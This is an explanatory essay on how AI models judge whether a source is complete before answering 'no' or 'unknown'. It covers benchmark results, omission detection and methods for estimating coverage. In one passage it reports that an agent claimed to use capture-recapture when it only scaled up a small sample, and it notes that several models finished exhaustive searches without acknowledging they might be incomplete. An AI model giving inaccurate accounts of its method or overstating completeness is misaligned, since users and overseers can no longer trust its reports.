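Suppose a search for the resting year returns ten pages about farming in the valley, and none of them mentions it. If the pages are the full results of a survey that asked every household how it uses its land, the model should answer "no". If they are only the ten highest-ranked pages, it should answer "unknown". The model therefore has to judge whether its source is complete. Two benchmarks from 2026 tested this judgement. Models erred mostly towards "no" in one and mostly towards "unknown" in the other.

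### Three ways to read a missing fact

Database designers have long had to decide what a missing entry means. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) explains the two traditional rules. Under the *closed-world assumption*, anything missing from the database is treated as false. This suits a company's staff list, since somebody who isn't on it almost certainly doesn't work there. Under the *open-world assumption*, anything missing is treated as unknown.

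The record gives Poland as Curie's only country of citizenship. Under a closed-world reading, anything missing from the record is false, so a reader would correctly conclude that she was not an Australian citizen but wrongly conclude that she was not a French one. Under an open-world reading, anything missing is unknown, which avoids that mistake but means the answer can never be "no". In *Machine Knowledge*, Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues (2021) point out that a database with 500 Bob Dylan songs would then have to return "maybe" when asked whether Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu.

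The *local closed-world assumption* is a compromise that treats a missing fact as false only in the parts of a database that somebody has declared complete. For example, an editor could declare the list of students Curie advised complete, but not the list of her citizenships. A query about whether she advised the physicist Louis de Broglie, who is not on the list, would then return "false", while a query about whether she was an Australian citizen would return "unknown".

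Weikum and colleagues also use "local closed-world assumption" for a shortcut that needs no declaration. The shortcut is to assume that a database with one value for a property has them all, so a person with one recorded child is taken to have no others. They report that this often works, because editors tend to record the basic facts about important people either fully or not at all. It fails for Curie's citizenships, and it would probably fail badly for the hill farmers, since a page that mentions their terraces would count as a full list of their farming customs. In the rest of this section, the term means the version with a declaration.

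### When a "no" is justified

Min and colleagues state the condition formally. Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope that the source describes. If the source doesn't contain the fact, the right answer is:

"no" if the source is complete for S(E) and S(q) ⊆ S(E); otherwise "unknown"

The symbol ⊆ means that the first scope lies entirely inside the second. Here is how the rule applies to three invented sources, none of which mentions a resting year:

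| Source | Complete for its own scope? | Scope contains the whole valley? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-use survey of every household in the valley | Yes | Yes | No |
| Land-use survey of every household in the lower valley | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Visitor's notes on farms across the valley | No | Yes | Unknown |

The lower-valley survey is the easiest to misuse, because it really is complete and its authors can honestly say so.

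In the earlier formula, this rule applies when coverage is exactly 1 and an empty result reduces the probability to zero. It doesn't account for a source that is 95% complete, which can still justify a fairly confident "no" when the prior is moderate. Both benchmarks use the strict rule, so they test a simpler skill than the irrigation planner needs.

### CROWN-QA

The main part of CROWN-QA, a benchmark that Min and colleagues published in August 2026, is 2,500 matched pairs of invented cases. The two cases in a pair have the same question and the same facts, which leave out the fact being asked about, and differ only in how the source is described. One question asks whether a fictional conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Three titles follow, none containing the phrase. The answer is "no" when the titles come from the conference's "master index" and "unknown"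 when they come from its "highlights digest". Other pairs concern student records, grant rules, medical contraindications and legal exceptions.

In half the pairs, the inadequate source is partial, like the digest. In the other half, it is complete but its scope is too narrow, like an index of main-track papers when the question is about all tracks. A model that always gives the same answer gets half the cases right but never both cases in a pair.

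With a plain prompt, all three models answered "no" too readily:

| Model | Over-closure | Under-closure | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% |

Over-closure here is the share of "unknown" cases that the model answered with "no", and under-closure is the share of "no" cases that it answered with "unknown". The plain prompt may have inflated the over-closure figures in the first column because it offered the labels "certified negative" and "unknown" without explaining when to use them. Over-closure fell in all three models once the prompt gave the rule.

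Partial sources were harder than narrow ones. With the plain prompt, Haiku got 69.0% of the pairs with a narrow source right but only 26.1% of those with a partial source. A likely reason is that the wording of a narrow source shows its limited scope, for example "main track" rather than "all tracks".

The models had the most trouble with sources that were only implied to be partial. With a prompt that gave the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, they got between 94.9% and 100% of the complete–partial pairs right when the evidence included an explicit statement of whether it was complete. With the same prompt, they got between 6.4% and 15.1% right when the only clue was the type of source, as with the master index and the highlights digest. Across the four main prompts, no model recognised more than 27.9% of the implicitly partial sources, and Gemma recognised none with three of those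 prompts.

A low recognition rate could just mean that a model tends to answer "no". A better measure is how much more often it answers "no" when the source type implies completeness than when it implies incompleteness. A perfect model would score 100 percentage points, and one that ignored the source type would score 0. Going by the published figures, Qwen scored about 11 with the plain prompt. With a prompt that made it check its own answer, it recognised many more of the implicitly partial sources (57.7%) but failed to treat nearly half of the complete ones as complete, so it still scored about 11. The best score for any model with any prompt was about 18, which means these models barely used the difference between source types such as an index and a digest.

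The models mostly trusted the indexes, although "the master index lists these titles" doesn't strictly rule out further titles and a careful reader might answer "unknown". Their typical mistake was to deny something because it wasn't in an "activity feed" or a "briefing summary", which is harder to excuse than answering "unknown" about an index. The test uses only eight such source names, though, and Min and colleagues report no scores for human readers, so nobody knows how far people would beat 18 points.

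### How prompts trade one error for the other

Min and colleagues tried seven prompts. Each cell gives over-closure, then under-closure:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.2% / 21.6% | 40.8% / 11.8% | 76.0% / 0.9% |
| Rule | 26.9% / 13.2% | 13.3% / 19.6% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
| Rule, with reasoning | 27.9% / 4.4% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 24.8% / 4.9% |
| Rule, "unknown" if in doubt | 13.0% / 30.6% | 12.1% / 21.7% | 31.0% / 6.8% |
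| Rule, then self-check | 8.8% / 42.3% | 16.6% / 13.1% | 51.8% / 2.0% |
| Written scopes | 20.4% / 14.0% | 13.3% / 11.0% | 55.6% / 1.9% |
| Written scopes, with reasoning | 24.6% / 4.0% | 17.6% / 6.6% | 40.3% / 1.6% |

Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when in doubt halved its over-closure and more than doubled its under-closure. The self-check pushed Qwen further in the same direction but pushed Haiku and Gemma slightly in the opposite direction. A prompt tuned on one model could therefore make another model worse.

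Min and colleagues conclude that prompts mostly redistribute errors, which slightly understates the benefit of reasoning. Adding reasoning to the rule clearly reduced one kind of error in each model without clearly increasing the other. But it helped little with implicitly partial sources, the kind that matters for the hill farmers. On those, Qwen and Haiku became slightly less accurate, and Gemma gained less than seven points from a base of zero.

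The "written scopes" prompt required the model to write down the question's scope, then what the source covered and how completely, and finally whether the source was complete for the question. Among the wrong answers, the first mistake was most often in the description of the source (50.1% for Qwen, 45.4% for Haiku and 72.0% for Gemma). A model that has described a highlights digest as a complete list can then apply the rule correctly and still answer wrongly. Min and colleagues note that these written fields may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

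### Real proceedings and drug labels

The second part of CROWN-QA uses real documents, arranged in 533 sets of three. In 266 of them the question is whether a phrase appears in any paper title from two collections of conference proceedings. The model sees every title from both collections, every title from one, or a selection from both. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models answered correctly this often:

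| Model | Both collections ("no") | One collection ("unknown") | Selection from both ("unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.7% | 99.6% | 66.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 98.1% | 27.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 100% | 93.6% | 3.4% |

The selection, which resembles what a search engine returns, was again the hardest case. Qwen did much better here than on the invented pairs, and with written scopes it scored above 90% in all three columns. With the same prompt, Haiku scored 12.0% and Gemma 1.9% on the selections. When Qwen received only the rule, it answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings, even though it had been given all the titles. Its good result therefore depended on the choice of prompt, and nobody could have known in advance which prompt to choose.

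The other 267 sets come from US drug labels. In one, the question is whether the warnings section of atropine's label contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model receives the whole section, one subsection, or the label's Highlights, which come with a statement that they omit some of the information needed to use the drug safely. With a plain prompt, Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "unknown" from the Highlights, but Haiku did so only 18.7% of the time. Adding reasoning to the rule raised Haiku's figure to 85.0%. Even an explicit warning that a source is incomplete may therefore have little effect on a model that answers immediately.

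### ClosureBench

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) states in every prompt how to treat missing facts, so models do not have to judge whether the source is complete. The benchmark has 320 scenarios, each in a closed-world, an open-world and a local closed-world version, for a total of 960 items.

In one scenario, a service may go live if it has passed its unit tests and has approval. A piece of software called Service F has passed its tests, but the record doesn't mention approval. The claim that Service F may go live is therefore "unknown" under the open-world rule and "false" under the closed-world rule. The local version of the closed-world rule lists the types of fact for which the record is complete. Here the list includes permission to go live, so the answer is again "false".

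In 128 of the scenarios, the record settles the question and the rule makes no difference. These easy items flatter the overall score. A model that treated every missing fact as unknown would get 70% of all items right while ignoring the rules completely. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore also report how often a model got all three versions right in the 192 scenarios where the rule matters. The last two columns below cover only the local version of those scenarios:

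| Model | All items | All three versions right | Local: should answer "false" | Local: should answer "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18% | 18.23% | 4.51% | 52.43% |
| Mistral Small | 80.38% | 27.60% | 31.60% | 31.25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31% | 68.75% | 49.65% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61% | 77.43% | 62.15% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59% | 78.47% | 56.95% | 100% |
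| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86% | 99.31% | 99.65% | 100% |

Three models never gave a definite answer to a question that should have stayed open, but they left open 38% to 50% of the questions they should have answered "false". For Mistral Medium, the counts imply that every scenario it failed included this mistake. The prompt stated that when the information about a type of fact is complete, any missing fact of that type is false, even if nothing explicitly denies it. Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score makes it unlikely that the items are unclear. Model size doesn't explain the difference either, since DeepSeek V4 Pro is much larger than Llama 4 Maverick.

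The mistake also affected the models' decisions. When they had to approve, deny or ask for more information, all but Maverick asked for more information in 21% to 46% of the cases where the record already justified a denial. An unnecessary question wastes time when a service is waiting to go live, but for the irrigation planner it means only one phone call to the farmers.

A further test comes closer to the planner's situation by splitting the evidence between a complete source and a partial one. DeepSeek V4 Flash left every open question open in the basic test, but here it treated 29.7% of the facts that should have stayed open as false. Having two sources with different coverage seems to have been enough to cause these errors. This matters for chatbots with search, which often combine an official register with a few web pages.

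### Why the two benchmarks disagree

CROWN-QA found mostly over-closure with plain prompts, while ClosureBench found mostly under-closure among its better models. To justify a "no", a model must work out what the source covers and then apply the rule for missing facts. Each benchmark puts most of the difficulty in a different step. In CROWN-QA's hardest cases, the model must infer coverage from a phrase like "briefing summary", and most failures occur at this first step. ClosureBench supplies the coverage, so the remaining difficulty is that models tend not to answer "no" unless a sentence in the prompt explicitly denies the claim.

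This explanation can't be complete. When CROWN-QA states coverage outright, the second step should be the only difficulty there too, but models given the rule and time to reason made few mistakes. ClosureBench asked for an answer followed by a rationale, and models may do worse when they answer before reasoning, though that is a guess. The difference could also come from the models, since the benchmarks share none, or from the prompts, which read like a logic exercise in ClosureBench and like ordinary prose in CROWN-QA. Running the same models on both benchmarks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

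The planner's question looks more like those in CROWN-QA, because search results don't come with a statement of what they cover and a user who asks about a valley doesn't supply a rule for missing facts. Over-closure is therefore the more likely error about the hill farmers. The evidence for this is indirect, because neither benchmark asks about thinly documented communities. CROWN-QA also tested only small models. ClosureBench included DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is large, but left out the strongest commercial models, which may well do better.

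### Noticing that something is missing

A model might also treat a source as complete because it doesn't notice the gaps. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AbsenceBench* by giving models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100 on a score that penalises both missed lines and false alarms. When the researchers instead added stray lines to poems, three models found them almost perfectly.

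Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on relevant parts of its input as it writes but has nothing to draw on where a line was removed. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" in each gap, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3. The result supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also makes the task easier by showing where lines are missing.

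These models date from 2025, and a short program can easily compare two documents. Wizwand's leaderboard *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)* lists a May 2026 system in which an older Claude model writes such a program. The system scores 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences, but only 44.7 on code changes. With the right tools, a model therefore no longer has much difficulty comparing two documents.

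But a program needs the original to compare against, and no complete list of the valley's customs exists. Newer models still show the weakness when they have no original. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had GPT-5.1 review lists of acceptable answers that contained planted errors. The model reliably spotted members that didn't belong. On lists with a known complete answer, it detected missing members no more often than it proposed the same additions to complete lists.

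*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that models checking clinical notes similarly overlook omissions. It explains that markers can't help there because anyone who knew where to put one would already know what was missing. An automated search for better instructions produced a partial remedy, which was to have the model check for each item on a list of expected items. A chatbot could do the same with farming customs by checking whether each source covers manure, irrigation turns and resting land. It would then find that none of the ten pages discusses resting land, which is a good reason to answer "unknown". The remedy works only for customs that someone thought to list.

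### An experiment with real communities

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether models deny the customs of thinly documented groups more often than those of well-documented ones. A test would need questions whose answers come from fieldwork rather than from the web. Researchers could choose pairs of communities with similar livelihoods, one well documented and one not, and ask households in each about the same list of customs, such as resting land or blessing tools at New Year. They would need to ask enough households to establish reliably that a custom is absent. For each group, they would then select equal numbers of customs that it has and customs that it lacks, and ask models whether the group practises each one.

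The scoring needs care, because a "no" about the hill farmers can be true and still unjustified. Suppose the test has 100 existing and 100 non-existent customs in each group, and a model gives these invented results:

| Group | "No" to existing customs | "No" to non-existent customs | Share of "no" answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 5 | 85 | 94% |
| Thinly documented | 60 | 65 | 52% |

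The last column shows that the model's denials about the second group are right barely more than half the time. A test that asked only about non-existent customs would not reveal this, because the model would score 85% for the first group and 65% for the second, which looks like a modest difference. A model that judged its sources well would answer "unknown" to most questions about the second group, including many where "no" is true.

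If models wrongly denied 10% of existing customs in one group and 30% in the other, about 62 independent questions per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Questions about the same village aren't independent, since a model that has no information about the place will tend to get them all wrong. A few questions about each of many communities would therefore be more informative than many questions about two.

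Researchers should ask the model each question three times: from memory, with web search, and with a set of field documents in the prompt. For the third, they could use CROWN-QA's method and describe the same documents either as a survey of every household or as a visitor's notes. A model that fails with search but not with the documents probably has trouble finding pages. If it answers "no" when the documents are described as a visitor's notes, it has treated a partial source as complete.

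Well-documented communities also differ from the others in wealth, language and fame, and matching can't remove all of those differences. Hiding some pages about the well-documented communities from the search tool would be a partial check. If the model's denials then rose, the missing pages would be the cause, although its answers might still draw on some of those pages from training.

The communities would have to agree to the questions and decide which answers outsiders may see. The researchers would also have to keep the answers off the web, because the test would stop working if later models learned them. Starting with anthropologists' unpublished field notes would be cheaper than doing new fieldwork, provided the notes record both what people do and what they said they don't do.

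## Estimating how much a source covers

The worked examples so far used an assumed coverage figure for the hill farmers' customs. Applying the formula to a real community requires estimating how many customs a source lacks without a full list of them. Most methods for doing this are based on how often the same item appears more than once.

### Capture-recapture

To estimate how many fish live in a pond, a biologist can catch some, mark them, put them back and make a second catch the next day. If 40% of the second catch is marked, she probably marked about 40% of the fish in the pond.

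To apply this *capture-recapture* method to customs, one needs two independent catalogues in place of the two catches. Suppose one catalogue lists 60 of a valley's customs, another lists 40, and 24 are in both. The first contains 24 of the second's 40 entries, or 60%, so it probably contains about 60% of all the customs. The estimated total is

60 × 40 / 24 = 100

Together, the catalogues list 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different customs, an estimated coverage of 76%.

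Suppose the valley has another 100 customs that nobody wrote down. The true total is now 200 and the true coverage is 38%, but the catalogues and their overlap are the same as before, so the estimated total is still 100. Adding more written catalogues wouldn't help, because none of them could contain an unwritten custom. If a custom had a prior probability of 0.5 and neither catalogue listed it, a reader who trusted the estimated coverage of 76% would lower that probability to 0.19, whereas the true coverage would lower it only to 0.38.

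Volunteers made a similar mistake in November 2026, when they began pruning a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that ran to about 175,000 files. Their rule was to delete any piece of code that no other file used. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, found 454,574 such pieces, but 96.5% of them were used within their own file. A more thorough text search would still have missed some uses, because they exist only in the compiled version. Takamatsu and colleagues use the term "catchability zero" for items that no source could record, and comparing sources will not show how many of these there are.

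### Sources that copy, and customs that are easy to notice

Capture-recapture also goes wrong when one catalogue's compiler has read the other. Suppose there are 100 written customs and the first catalogue lists 60. The second compiler copies 20 of those and adds 20 other customs, 12 of which are also in the first catalogue. The overlap is 32, so the estimated total is 75 instead of 100. Together the catalogues list 68 customs, which is 91% of the estimated total but only 68% of the actual one.

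Copying may be especially common in smaller languages. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) reports that removing duplicates cut 22.4% of the documents from an Armenian web collection, while the same procedure cut only 0.9% from a Russian collection gathered by the same crawler. This compares only two languages, and the Armenian text came largely from news sites that republish each other's stories.

Even independent compilers tend to notice the same things. Suppose a valley has 50 festivals, each with a 90% chance of entering any given catalogue, and 50 household customs, each with a 20% chance. Judging by their overlap, two catalogues would together seem to cover about 95% of the 100 practices, but they would really cover about 68%, and only 36% of the household customs. Estimating each group separately gives the correct total of 50 for each, but the researcher has to know which groups to separate.

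In 1998 Lawrence and Giles estimated the size of the web from the overlap between six search engines. The engines were not independent, so the estimate was only a lower bound, as Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026) recount in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*. A later reanalysis that allowed for some pages being easier to find than others gave a figure about 2.5 times as large.

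Matching errors have the opposite effect. If the two catalogues spell six of their 24 shared customs so differently that nobody matches them, the estimated total rises from 100 to 133. In the Riemann project, 18% of the matches a simple text search made between files were false. When Takamatsu and colleagues used that search as one of the two captures, they overestimated the number of uses by 22%. The true number was 74,660, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 90,654 to 91,930. It was narrow because the sample was large, and it did not allow for false matches.

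### Good-Turing estimation

*Good-Turing estimation* needs only one collection, as long as the same thing can appear in it several times. Alan Turing devised it while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimated probability that the next observation will be of something new is

number of things seen exactly once / total number of observations

Suppose a folklorist reads travellers' accounts of the valley and notes 200 mentions of 70 different customs. If 30 of the customs appear only once, the chance that the next mention will be of a new custom is about 30/200, or 15%. The accounts therefore cover about 85% of mentions, in the sense that about 85% of further mentions would be of customs the folklorist has already noted. They cover a smaller share of the customs themselves, because travellers mention some customs far more often than others.

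A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the minimum number of customs. It divides the square of the number seen once by twice the number seen twice, then adds the result to the number found. If ten customs appear exactly twice, the total is at least about 70 + 30² / (2 × 10) = 115, so the folklorist has found at most about 61% of the customs that travellers could have mentioned.

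These estimates can be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a mathematical guarantee for the Good-Turing estimate when observations are independent. With 200 observations, the estimate is guaranteed to be within about 36 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. With 10,000, the margin is about five points. Typical errors are smaller, but a folklorist's estimate of 15% from 200 mentions is still approximate.

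*Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an AI agent that had to use a small sample to estimate how many useful documents a collection held. On its first attempt, the agent claimed to use capture-recapture but only scaled up from about 30 documents. On a later attempt, it drew 450 times and saw 391 different documents, 336 of them once and 51 twice. The chance that the next draw would be new was therefore about 75%, and Chao's formula estimates a total of about 1,498 documents, of which the agent had not seen about 1,100.

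Copying can make the Good-Turing estimate useless. If another website reposted every account the folklorist had read, no custom would appear only once, and the estimated chance of finding a new one would fall from 15% to zero.

The estimate also applies only to the process that produced the observations. Collecting more travellers' accounts might eventually reveal every custom that travellers notice, but it would not reveal the customs that farmers hide from them. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies a Good-Turing method to estimate how much of a language model's knowledge has not yet appeared in its output. If someone asked a chatbot for the valley's customs a thousand times and it stopped producing new ones, they would have a good estimate of how many customs the chatbot could list, but not of how many the valley has.

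### Wikidata's missing cathedrals

Wikidata is a free database that volunteers and programs edit. In *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*, Luggen, Difallah and colleagues (2019) treated its edits as captures. They divided the edit history into 30-day periods and counted an item as seen in a period if any edit referred to it. Their simplest estimate of a class's true size is the number of items seen so far divided by one minus the Good-Turing probability that the next observation will be a new item.

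They tested this and three other estimators on eight classes for which they had an outside count. The last column below is derived approximately from their published convergence scores, which measure how far the simplest estimator's total was from the number already recorded.

| Class | In Wikidata | Outside count | Actual coverage | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech municipalities | 6,256 | 6,258 | 100% | 100% |
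| Van Gogh paintings | 848 | 864 | 98% | 100% |
| Skyscrapers | 4,222 | 4,669 | 90% | 90% |
| Volcanoes | 1,273 | 1,500 | 85% | 93% |
| Hospitals | 10,215 | 12,090 | 84% | 93% |
| Video game consoles | 144 | 184 | 78% | 96% |
| Mexican cathedrals | 63 | 93 | 68% | 98% |
| Mountains | 444,222 | 1,000,809 | 44% | 75% |

The estimator did well on skyscrapers and on the two classes that were nearly complete. It was badly wrong about cathedrals, probably because editors kept returning to the ones already listed. The 63 cathedrals had 387 sightings, about six each, so few had appeared only once. But an editor who corrects the date on an existing entry is not sampling at random from all the cathedrals in Mexico. Razniewski and colleagues note that, in general, the method works only if the sightings come from the real world and not from the database.

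Other estimators can overestimate. One that allows for some items being easier to see than others put the number of consoles at about twice what Wikidata held, well above the true number. Bulk imports cause similar overestimates, because they add many items that editors have seen only once. Luggen and colleagues recommend two estimators that had lower errors overall, but identifying the error about cathedrals still required an outside count, and no such count exists for the customs of most valleys.

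### Predicting which entries are complete

The survey by Razniewski and colleagues also covers methods that predict whether a particular list, such as the awards a person has won, is complete. This is easiest when a document states the total. In the survey's example, the database lists two of the 37 awards Marie Curie won, or 5.4%.

Without a stated total, a program can judge whether a list is complete by combining weak signals, such as whether the list has stayed the same in recent editions of the database or whether the person has a long Wikipedia page. People check some lists by hand, and the program learns from them which combinations of signals go with complete lists. In the experiments the survey reports, this method had an F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses) between 90% and 100% for nine of ten kinds of fact, all except spouses.

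Results this good probably won't carry over to the hill farmers. Some of the ten were easy, such as place of birth, where a single entry is nearly always the full list. The signals can also mislead when few people are interested in a subject. A list of the valley's customs that hasn't changed for five years could be complete, but more likely nobody has looked at it. People labelling the training examples can usually check only against other written sources, so a program trained on their labels would learn to recognise lists that match the written record.

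### How much of the web a crawl contains

A single crawl can't reveal what it missed, but repeated crawls of the same sites can. Paris, Paris and Baumann compared 15 crawls of German university websites, made between 2013 and 2021. Each started from about 150 sites and stopped after about 100 million records. Two crawls can differ because pages disappeared in between or because each crawl missed some of the pages that existed. To separate these causes, the researchers modelled the pages as balls in an urn. Between crawls, someone replaces a fixed share of the balls, and each crawl draws a random handful. The expected share of one crawl's pages that reappear in another is then

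c × αᵗ

Here c is the coverage, α is the share of pages that survive a year, and t is the number of years between the crawls. The overlap shrinks as t grows because more pages disappear. Extending the trend back to t = 0 gives the overlap that two crawls would have if they ran at the same moment, which equals the coverage.

The best fit was α = 0.73 and c = 0.46, so each crawl captured about 46% of the pages it could have reached. With these values, crawls a year apart should share about 34% of their pages, and crawls two years apart about 25%. The model explained 95% of the variation in the data.

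The 46% doesn't account for pages the crawler could never have reached, such as those behind a login or on sites that no starting page leads to. It also depends on the crawls being roughly random samples. If a crawler keeps returning to the same well-linked pages, its crawls overlap too much and its coverage looks too high. Common Crawl's stable core of sites has this effect, so Paris and colleagues could not describe that crawl with a single coverage figure. When they added a core to the model of the German crawls, the core held about 6% of the pages, and coverage of the rest was estimated at about 51%.

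In the earlier hill farmers example, this method could at best improve one number, the 0.6 chance that a crawler copies a page once it is online. An average over German universities is a poor guide even to that number for a village school with one incoming link.

A quicker check is to compare a small search with a larger one. *Beyond Questions* (2026) reports that the first 20 web documents about a person or thing contained on average 55% of the information found in the first 50 and 41% of that found in the first 200. A model that reads 20 documents therefore covers at most about 41% of what exists on such subjects, since even 200 documents won't contain everything.

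### Checks from outside the written record

Interviews can reveal customs that comparing catalogues would miss. In the first example, the valley has 200 customs and the catalogues list 76. If a fieldworker asks farmers what they do and records 50 customs at random, about 19 of them will be in the catalogues. Her estimate of coverage is then 19/50, or 38%, which matches the true figure of 76/200. She can make this estimate without a complete list of customs, as long as the chance of recording a custom doesn't depend on whether anyone has written about it.

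The sample can also be fairly small. If 12 of 100 customs from interviews appear in a source, the source probably covers between 7% and 20% of such customs. That is precise enough to conclude that a missing record is weak evidence that a custom doesn't exist.

Large-scale fieldwork has found big gaps in published sources. In *Ethnobotanical Knowledge Is Vastly Under-Documented in Northwestern South America*, Cámara-Leret, Paniagua-Zambrana and colleagues (2014) compared 255 publications on palm uses, spanning some sixty years, with 2,201 interviews they conducted in 68 communities over 18 months. They had expected the publications to contain more overall, but the interviews yielded more palm uses for 19 of the 22 Indigenous groups that appeared in both. The researchers also recorded palm uses from 19 other groups for which the publications had none. Palms are among the best-studied plants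 in the region, so the gaps for other plants are probably larger.

However, the literature listed more palm uses than the interviews did for the Amazon as a whole and for three of the 22 groups. Fieldwork misses uses too, so one round of interviews is not a complete record. The comparison is also mainly of how many uses each source had. Calculating coverage would require knowing how many of the uses from the interviews were already in print.

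A census covers nearly everyone but includes few questions. A researcher could use one to list every village in the district, then count how many a source describes. Many agricultural censuses also record temporarily fallow land. But if the whole valley leaves all its fields fallow in the same year, once every seven years, a census has a six-in-seven chance of missing the fallow year.

Researchers can use representative surveys to ask a random sample more detailed questions. If none of 60 randomly chosen households in the valley rests its fields, the true share is probably below 5%. This limit, at 95% confidence, is three divided by the number of households sampled. National surveys are much less useful for small places. A survey of 2,000 people in a country of 20 million would usually include nobody from a valley of 700.

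Using oral archives takes less work than conducting new interviews. Researchers could take recordings whose contents have never been online, list the customs that speakers mention, and count how many of those customs a model or search engine can find. Archives have their own bias, since a linguist who collected word lists and folk tales may never have asked about farming.

None of these checks is fully independent of the written record. The customs that farmers readily describe to a fieldworker are probably also the ones earlier visitors wrote about, which makes a source seem to cover more than it does. Customs that people hide from every outsider won't appear in interviews either.

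### Rough coverage classes

Nobody will measure coverage for every community and topic. With 7,000 languages, 20 topics and 100 customs for each combination, researchers would need to collect 14 million customs. A model could instead assign each combination to a rough class and use one coverage figure for the whole class. The table shows what this does to the probability of a custom with a prior of 0.5 after an empty search:

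| Class | True coverage | Figure used | Probability using that figure | Probability using true coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely documented | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Patchy | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.47 |
| Good | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Nearly complete | 0.9 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.09 |

In the lowest class, rounding changes the answer by less than two percentage points, so a model doesn't need an exact figure for the hill farmers. In the "good" class, the error can reach about 14 points. In the top class, the error is small at this prior but grows if the custom was already likely before the search. For example, with a prior of 0.9, an empty search leaves the custom with a probability of 0.47 if coverage is 0.9, but 0.08 if coverage is 0.99.

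Choosing the wrong class causes a larger error than rounding within the right one. If a model treats the valley as well documented, it will put the probability of the resting year at 0.23 instead of 0.49. This could easily happen if the model uses one class per community and the valley's festivals are well described, so the class should also depend on the topic. When either of two classes is plausible, a model can average their coverage, weighted by how likely each one is. If it assigns a 70% chance that the valley is barely documented and a 30% chance that it is well documented, the average coverage is about 0.25 and the probability of the resting year after an empty search is 0.43.

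Applying one correction to a mixed group can be worse than applying none. Takamatsu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on mathematics textbooks, in which 821 items had no citations. When the researchers removed citations between books, that number rose to 878. A correction that assumed the missing citations were spread evenly lowered it to 494, much further from the true number.

Models shouldn't choose the class based on their own estimate of how complete a search is. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SeekerGym*, gave six models passages from a Wikipedia article or a research survey and had them estimate what share of the full text they had seen. All six tended to guess too high when they had seen almost nothing, and four were less accurate than they would have been by always guessing the average. Even the best model's guesses needed a margin of 38 percentage points either side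 to contain the true share 90% of the time, so a guess of 50% gave a range of 12% to 88%. Most of these models were small or old, but newer agents can also be overconfident. In *MExAS* (2026), a test of exhaustive search, OpenAI's GPT-6 models finished 184 of 200 runs without acknowledging that the search might be incomplete. Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged it in 72 of 100 runs.

A better way is to predict the class from facts about the community, such as how many people are online, whether the language has a standard spelling and whether anyone has published a study of the topic. Researchers would then check the predictions against interviews in a sample of communities, which must include places nobody has studied. If the palm researchers had used only the 22 groups already in the literature, they would have overestimated coverage for the other 19, which had none.

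## How a model could report that it found nothing

The chatbot's answer to the irrigation planner, "There is no evidence of such a custom", was ambiguous as well as overconfident. "No evidence" can mean that nobody has studied the question, that somebody looked and found nothing, or that something contradicts the claim. *What we've got here is a failure to communicate scientific evidence* (Sotala, 2013) describes a scientist who tells an enthusiast that there is no scientific evidence for a new way to lose weight. The scientist means roughly that the method might work but the successes so far could be coincidence. The enthusiast could easily take this to mean that it doesn't work.

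In 2021 the blogger Scott Alexander called the phrase "no evidence" a red flag for bad science communication. One of his complaints, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reply *Law of No Evidence*, was that people use it about both absurd vaccine death tolls and whether parachutes save lives. Alexander suggested saying "no evidence either way" about things nobody has investigated, and saying plainly that scientists think a remedy doesn't work when that is what they think.

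Alexander then found a case where he could measure the difference. A newspaper reported that there was no evidence the Omicron variant of COVID-19 was milder than Delta, because one study had not found a significant difference. In *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post*, he looked up how forecasters on the website Metaculus responded to the study. They lowered the probability that Omicron was less lethal from 72% to 63%, and later raised it to 80%. An empty search of a source with coverage of about 0.34 would cause the same initial drop. The study was weak evidence against the claim, but the headline made it sound like a denial.

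Mowshowitz thinks the phrase is usually a dishonest way to make "not proven in a proper trial" sound like "false". Several commenters on his post thought that speakers were more often confused or trying to sound serious. The motive hardly matters for a chatbot, because a model has presumably learned the phrase from text that uses it in every sense, and the phrase misleads the planner either way.

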